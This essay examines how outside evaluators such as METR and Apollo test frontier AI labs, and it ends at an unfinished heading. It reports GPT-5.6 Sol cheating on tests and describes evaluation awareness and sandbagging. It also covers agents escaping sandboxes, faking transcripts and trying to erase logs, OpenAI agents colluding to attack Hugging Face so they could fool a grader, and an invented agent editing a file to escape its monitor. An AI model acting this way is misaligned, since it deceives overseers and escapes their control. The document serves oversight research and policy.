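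Amazon's finding reached a cabinet secretary and led to government action within about a day. The public learned of the problem because the action was so drastic. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and Anthropic had to explain why it had disappeared. If officials had privately asked for a better classifier and Anthropic had agreed, neither would have needed to mention the jailbreak.

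Secrecy about a jailbreak makes sense until the developer has fixed it. After that, secrecy mainly prevents outsiders from judging whether officials overreacted to a warning or ignored it. Moussouris could challenge the government's judgment of Amazon's report only because Anthropic had shown it to her.

CAISI's independence also matters because officials control publication. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

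The center is not well placed to resist pressure. It has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is running it in the meantime. The last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor was fired after only days in the job.

The center still publishes guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train and evaluate AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies define a control incident as one in which agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. The invented case, in which an agent edited a settings file to escape its monitor, would probably qualify.

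The guidance asks organisations to share information about control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. It also asks them to tell the public as early as feasible, "where appropriate". A lab could therefore report the edited file to both agencies, decide that a public statement was not appropriate, and still follow the guidance.

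## Tests of finished models by METR and Apollo Research

Until recently, METR and Apollo Research mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. Evaluators can learn a lot from such tests about what a model can do, but they rarely hear about incidents that happened during training or internal use unless the developer chooses to mention them.

### The standard engagement

The developer chooses who will test the model and what they will look for. Before OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025, METR measured how well it could work on its own, Apollo looked for scheming, and a company called Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills. The American and British government institutes also tested it. OpenAI described these arrangements in its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no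 outside tests of its model, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to name its evaluators.

The evaluators of o3 worked through an API, first with early checkpoints and later with the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. They could send more requests than ordinary customers, up to a cap. The longest continuous access any of them had lasted between two and three weeks, and METR complained then that it had too little time.

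In July 2026, several evaluators told Axios that they now sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They said they often had to share one API connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that September (METR, 2026).

Evaluators can also get access that customers don't. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has given evaluators models with fewer safeguards, some of its own test results and, in several cases, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers usually keep the raw text of this reasoning private, but an evaluator may need it to notice sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

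The developer then reviews what the evaluator wrote. METR drafted a summary of its work on Opus 5.5, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic published it in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it sometimes writes its own summary of an evaluator's findings. It shows the evaluator any summary it plans to publish, but has the final say over what goes into a system card.

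METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its safety policy, or assessing whether the model had good or bad intentions. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says only that external testing was "consistent with" the company's own conclusion about AI research. This is accurate, but someone who read only the summary might think METR had approved the conclusion itself.

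### What the contracts allow

OpenAI has published what it describes as illustrative excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. Under these terms, almost everything an evaluator learns is confidential, as are the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. An evaluator may publish non-commercial research if OpenAI first approves it in writing.

The rules are looser for a model that anyone can use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who test a released model independently can publish without OpenAI's approval. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models.

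But the excerpts keep results from unreleased versions confidential even after the launch. If an early checkpoint attacked an outside server during an evaluator's test, and OpenAI trained the behaviour away before release, the evaluator would still need OpenAI's permission to publish what she saw. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a warning would not be much use.

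The same excerpt allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. None of the excerpts lets an evaluator voluntarily warn a regulator or a company attacked by a model, though the full contracts may.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would not use its review to approve or reject conclusions about risk. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had given much the same warning about its work in 2023.

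The informal understanding seems to have worked here. It's hard to know whether it would survive a finding that threatened a major launch.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators payment in cash, free use of its models, or both, and says payment never depends on the results. METR accepts only free use of models, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided it.

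METR doesn't seem short of money. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in August METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in the whole of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR has clearly grown less dependent on anything a lab could pay it. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

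METR still needs the labs for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and he thought this was why testing windows were short and API access was limited.

Commercial evaluators also need the labs' business. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic is paying directly for Accenture's contribution. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Speaking to CNBC, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor who published an unfavourable report would stop getting work.

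Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool.

Good tests are also expensive. EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier AI company dismissed this, saying its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet. Axios published the story on 24 July, the day before the start of AISI's own incident, in which the agents also had open internet access.

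### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR learned a lot about GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's cooperation, but its main result was still uncertain. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about its safety practices.

METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR based its estimate on more than 100 coding tasks, which each take people between a few minutes and a day.

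Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended enormously on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
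|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. If it cheated because it could not solve the task, counting the attempt as a success makes the model look far too capable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide range.

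METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is less independent than it would have been if METR's own test had worked.

OpenAI also volunteered information to METR about incidents inside the company. These included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment, that is, of the model pursuing aims OpenAI did not intend. An evaluator testing a finished model can therefore learn about internal incidents. The public learned of these through a post that OpenAI had approved, which gives no dates, no count of the incidents and no description of any single case.

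METR found the incidents partly reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring was catching clumsy misbehaviour and the company was passing it on, OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to evade detection. It said a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not rule this out, because ruling it out requires deep access to internal systems.

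The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack suggests that METR had good reason to be cautious about how much it could tell from outside. It does not directly contradict what METR wrote about OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployment, because it happened during a test.

### When a model knows it is in a test

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Apollo found an early example in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reproduces a case in which the model correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. Apollo could tell why only because it could read the model's reasoning, which the model did not seem to realise anyone would read.

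Because Claude believed it was being tested, the result is considerably weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation, which is what Apollo wanted to know.

The problem has grown since then. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, put test awareness at 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models. He described models searching for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoning about what the grader wanted. He also reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a single transcript because it suggests that awareness changes what models do, rather than just being more common in models that would have behaved well anyway.

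Evaluation awareness can also distort capability tests, since a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. But it mostly casts doubt on reassuring results. If a model attacks a server even though it suspects it is being tested, the result is still worrying.

In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and giving outside evaluators standard forms of access. Apollo Research (2026) has also called for deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Even when a model is unaware that it is being tested, a test may not predict much about real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside a test's specific settings.

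### Why the final checkpoint hides most incidents

A final checkpoint does not contain a record of what earlier versions of the model did or how the developer reacted.

Developers also fix a lot of bad behaviour during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a developer can respond when a model learns to exploit a faulty grader, the program that scores its work. The developer can repair the grader and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, so the finished model may never have learned the trick. This is good for customers, but an evaluator who tests only the finished model won't know that anything went wrong.

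Apollo is more worried about fixes that hide a problem. A developer who notices alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning, and with enough of this training the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while its aims stay the same. Apollo argues that a scheming model could escape detection in the final checkpoint if it chose carefully when to misbehave and people could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behaviour. An earlier checkpoint might be less careful or easier to understand. Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this.

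Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run itself. In the least intrusive version, the developer would run Apollo's tests on intermediate checkpoints and return the results. With more access, an evaluator could inspect the training data. For a first trial, Apollo suggests sharing only the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently, or using an old training run whose secrets matter less.

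Apollo also proposes a "process review", in which the developer would record what it saw go wrong in training and what it changed in response. This is the closest of Apollo's proposals to an incident log, but it would probably miss the invented case in which an agent edited a settings file to escape its monitor. That agent was doing a job for the lab, and the engineer's fix did not change any model's training.

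Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in persuading labs to allow them. Still, it has a good practical argument. Testing a final checkpoint can delay a launch, whereas an evaluator could study a training run in progress.

Published after the Hugging Face attack, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may appear during internal deployment. Many also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the developer with an employee's access. The day after publishing this, Hobbhahn told a US Senate subcommittee that the tools for detecting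 misaligned AI were getting worse, as he recounts in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026).

Apollo is right about the timing, because a test of the finished model comes too late to stop an attack by an earlier version. Such a test can still give some warning about later models. METR had reported in June that Sol broke the rules of METR's tests to get better scores, and the Hugging Face attack also began with agents breaking out of a test.

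The developers can answer that these tests were meant to measure capability. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says outside assessments are particularly valuable when a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability or has new kinds of safeguards. It says they complement rather than replace a company's internal safety processes. METR also chose to focus on capability when it tested Sol, because it thought current models' limited capability did more than their alignment to limit the risk of catastrophe.

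This is a fair defence against the charge that evaluators should have caught the Hugging Face attack, since nobody had asked them to watch OpenAI's agents during development. But accepting it also means accepting most of Apollo's argument, because if tests of finished models are for measuring capability, outsiders need another way to find out what models do inside the labs. METR had already begun to try one, using internal information from four companies for its Frontier Risk Report.

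## METR's Frontier Risk Report on four companies' internal agents

On 19 May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally that February and March. The companies let METR see much more than a model about to launch. But of the 44 incidents METR went on to list, only two came from what the companies told it privately.

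### What METR examined

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. It also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four.

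METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

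The evidence on the agents' motives included the incidents, the companies' training incentives and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. It knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

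Opportunity depended mostly on monitoring. The most advanced models needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR thought monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company.

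METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected that within months such deployments would become harder to stop.

A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the company hasn't trained the model to write reasoning that merely looks good, which is the hidden fix that worries Apollo. METR ran its own experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, but it relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models to make their reasoning look legible. A company could say this honestly and still be wrong, because training can have unintended effects.

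### Where the 44 incidents came from

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue that accompanies the report, covers cases in which an agent deliberately did something clearly against its user's intention. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It keeps adding to the catalogue, so the number of cases may change.

| Source | Incidents | How METR obtained them |
|---|---|---|
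| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | An AI agent searched public documents |
| METR's tests of the companies' models | 18 | METR picked them from the cheating it found |
| The companies' private disclosures | 2 | Companies shared them anonymously |

Twenty-four of the 44 were already public. METR believes most of these happened during real use, but the published descriptions often gave too little detail for METR to grade or interpret them with much confidence.

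The 18 incidents from METR's tests are the best independent evidence in the catalogue, because METR could read the transcripts and didn't have to rely on a company to disclose them. They also show how models that may not have been public could behave. But they happened while agents worked on METR's tasks, so they don't show anything that went wrong inside a company. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and chose the most interesting after what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review".

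The remaining two incidents are the only ones in the catalogue that became public because a company had described them to METR in confidence. Outsiders cannot tell which company either incident came from.

METR hid the developers' identities for only some incidents. Those it took from system cards and the blog post were already tied to Anthropic or OpenAI, and Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* named both companies in describing examples from the research. None of the 24 public incidents came from Google or Meta, but this is very weak evidence that their agents behaved better. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 largely because it publishes detailed system cards, so using the catalogue to rank the companies would penalize it for its openness.

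According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the incidents included agents escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments), giving themselves extra permissions, making up results and trying to hide what they had done. METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

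METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the incidents within each tier, although seven of the 44 involved that model. This is a bit awkward, but METR released the scores and its grading instructions, so others can check them.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR says routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if the companies had applied it.

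This last finding offers limited reassurance. If an agent had erased its logs, the company might not know, so the incident would probably not have appeared in a system card or in the company's answers to METR. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

In the invented case from the start, an agent edited a settings file to escape its monitor. That would have been more serious in this respect than anything in the catalogue. METR would have learned of it only if somebody preparing the company's answers had found the engineer's two-line ticket, understood it and decided to send it.

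Later reporting suggests how much a company might leave out. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving the two companies' models, according to an Axios story relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. That count is not directly comparable with the two incidents METR received, because it covers a later period, includes failed attempts, and comes partly from tests that deliberately pushed models to misbehave. Even if only a small fraction of these incidents would have met METR's definition, two is a tiny sample.

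### What the companies could remove

The four companies did not have the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish and made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement over some of METR's earlier work, in which it had to submit reports for approval.

After METR wrote its private reports, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have METR redact or anonymise any of them. A company couldn't stop METR from publishing a harsh conclusion, but it could remove non-public evidence that would have persuaded a sceptical reader.

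Any company could also leave without public notice, for any reason, until it approved the use of its information. If METR had found something alarming at one company, that company could have withdrawn before giving approval, and METR could then have published a report about the others without mentioning that the company had taken part. The terms METR describes in its executive summary include no exception that would let it warn a government or the public in that situation.

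METR told readers about redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. It said that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not always mention these cuts.

This rule is sensible for readers who want to know whether METR's overall risk judgment is sound, but it works poorly for those who want to know what happened. METR could have left out a serious incident, without noting the omission, if the incident didn't affect whether agents could keep a rogue deployment running.

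METR says that its need for good relationships with the companies also affected what it wrote. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, though a careful author would leave out such a claim anyway. METR stands by its conclusions and says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

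Not all of METR's later agreements were stronger. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their work, though it removed nothing. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could at least tell readers about the redactions and describe what was missing.

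### Whether pooling helps

Covering several companies in one report should make it easier for each of them to disclose something embarrassing. With four participants, an anonymous incident could have happened at any of them, so the company that shares it doesn't have to face the bad press alone. This partly solves the problem Arnold and Llerena identified, that companies that are more open attract more scrutiny.

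It's hard to say how well this worked. The report includes only two incidents from the four companies, although they may have told METR about others and then had them removed. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when everybody knew which company was involved. So anonymity may not be essential, at least for incidents that a company doesn't find too damaging.

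Pooling may have been more useful for general facts. It let METR tell the public that the companies' monitors varied in quality, when no company would have wanted to disclose weaknesses in its own. But customers and regulators who read this still don't know whose monitors are weak, and each company can assume, or pretend, that METR meant another.

A pooled report is better suited to informing policy than to responding to incidents. Legislators deciding whether to regulate internal AI use can learn from METR's conclusions without knowing which company did what. Unlike the companies' own publications, the report also gave them an assessment of several companies by outsiders who had seen some of the private evidence. But an official who wanted to stop a particular agent, or warn the owner of a server it had broken into, would need the company's name and the details quickly.

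METR's report was too slow to serve as an alarm, and METR never designed it as one. It came out nine weeks after the assessment window closed, when an incident from the first day of the window would have been three months old. That delay was reasonable for a long report whose evidence needed clearance from four companies. In May, METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the pilot and the planned repeat. According to OpenAI's later technical report, as described by Tom's Hardware, the models responsible had been leaving each other messages since May, the month METR published its report. METR's assessment covered February and March, so it could not have included those messages, however honestly OpenAI answered.

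Holding several companies' secrets in one place also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026, attackers used a flaw in an app one of its researchers was running to steal a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR believes that attackers did not reach any in this or a related incident, although some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle. A company deciding whether to give METR its incident logs might reasonably worry about this, particularly if holding its rivals' logs would make METR a more attractive target.

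More frequent reports would reduce the delay but not eliminate it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers continuously and publish detailed findings at least every quarter. They also want each developer to publish a response listing the recommendations it will adopt. A quarterly report could still come three months after an incident, so they recommend a targeted investigation after any serious one.

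After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that companies and the federal government should both tell the public more about such incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

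A full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. By then, OpenAI had announced that it would work with METR to assess how its agents had behaved in the attack.

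## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool the scoring program.

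In OpenAI's early account, relayed by The Decoder, the agents broke in to steal the solutions. The fuller explanation came from three outsiders whom OpenAI let into its San Francisco offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents already had the answers, so hiding the answers better would not have stopped them. Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

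### The terms

METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work that evening. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
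- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate in a significant way?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question, which is a fair one, though a "yes" shifts some of the blame from the model to the test. The answer was yes. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot break into 30–40% of its target programs through the intended flaw, and an agent given an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat.

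The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and relied on OpenAI to supply the data they requested.

### How the evidence grew

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and their understanding of the incident changed a lot each time. Most of the evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

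| Visit | Main evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day | Nothing with much confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts and the full message board | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
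| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the full message board | A detailed chronology, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

To check whether they had enough transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. With a complete set, they should have found nearly every author. In August, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts, the same method located the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more.

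This check matters because OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and investigators can easily mistake a few hundred vivid transcripts for the whole incident. The check let the investigators measure how much was missing, which is much better than asking the company whether it had handed over everything.

On the last visit, the investigators also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had made the record show one command while it ran another, or had otherwise faked a result. The cases they found were small, obvious tests meant to deceive the scoring program, not people. The finding is still one of the most worrying, because the investigators were reading these same transcripts and could not rule out better-hidden fakes. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the second visit, the public report would probably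 have missed this.

None of the 44 incidents METR catalogued in May involved an agent erasing evidence from its logs. Many of the July agents tried to do this, but as far as the investigators could tell, none succeeded. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

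The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had considered it. One agent noticed some exposed passwords and reasoned that reporting them was not its task. Many others wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their instructions, and a few had ethical doubts. This rarely changed what they did, though one agent refused to take part.

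The agents' reasoning therefore contained plenty that a monitor could have flagged. The investigators could not say why OpenAI failed to stop the attack, because the seven questions did not cover how well its safeguards worked.

### Relying on a model that took part

The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Copies of Sol searched the transcripts, classified what the agents were doing and picked out passages for the investigators to read. These copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly.

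Longer visits would have helped, but the investigators would still have needed AI to get through the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If a typical transcript had two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read it, and more than 60 working years to read all 1,300.

Sol made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk called Sol "very credulous" in an interview for the Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

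In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a label that made it look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

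The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called their work a "slop-vestigation". He had no strong reason to think Sol would sabotage this investigation, but he expects that to change with future models, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

Using another developer's model might have reduced the risk that Sol would protect copies of itself, but it would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's raw chains of thought to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's machines but might have done the analysis less well.

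Some of the investigation's findings are more reliable than others. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly solid, because a simple text search found nearly that many transcripts mentioning the message board. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's assessment of what each agent was doing. The reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker still, because it relies on Sol to recognise deception, and Sol tended to interpret the agents' behaviour charitably. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that they also had the impression that deception was rare, but their own search was still under way.

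### What happened outside the agreed dates

OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator control of an internal software repository that day. The investigators could not check whether this was the first time. By coincidence, METR published its partly reassuring evaluation of Sol on the same day.

The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages agents had left there. OpenAI approved restarting the experiments on 7 July. By the following evening the agents were exchanging messages again.

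The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. For the rest of that period they relied on attestations, which are a developer's formal statements that something is true. OpenAI attested that the switch had wiped the old messages and that the investigators were not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. So for the first 11 of the 18 days in scope, the report rests mainly on OpenAI's word, though it does identify which facts OpenAI attested to.

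The investigation's end date also excluded the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. As a result, outside investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face but not the part of the incident that happened entirely inside OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues also could not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would work, so nobody outside the company could investigate why it had restarted the experiments within three days of an outage caused by its agents. OpenAI's own report, published the same day as METR's, covered the whole two months in less depth. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed by how little reflection it contained on the company's decisions and safety culture, and found METR's report far more revealing. METR did not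 see OpenAI's report before publication, though OpenAI had seen several drafts of METR's.

According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had shown a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. OpenAI had already disclosed in a conference talk that agents were using such boards in training that month. The new information in the footnote is that staff saw this as a habit of the models, which took several forms. This partly answers whether the July behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, a question the agreement had left out. The investigators learned this by talking to staff, and could easily have missed it if they had received only files.

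The footnote does not give the date when staff recognised the pattern. Axios reports that OpenAI's teams spotted signs as early as May that agents were taking unexpected actions and escaping their test environments, while The Indian Express says the agents broke through several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing. Both accounts could be true if staff saw odd behaviour but did not understand how serious it was. A regulator would care a great deal whether OpenAI missed the warning signs or noticed them and carried on, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

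The investigators also could not discuss whether the agents had hacked other targets unrelated to reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder. If an investigator had found evidence on the message board of another victim, the report could not have included it. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outside investigators ought to be able to tell the public if it does.

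### What a root-cause investigation would need

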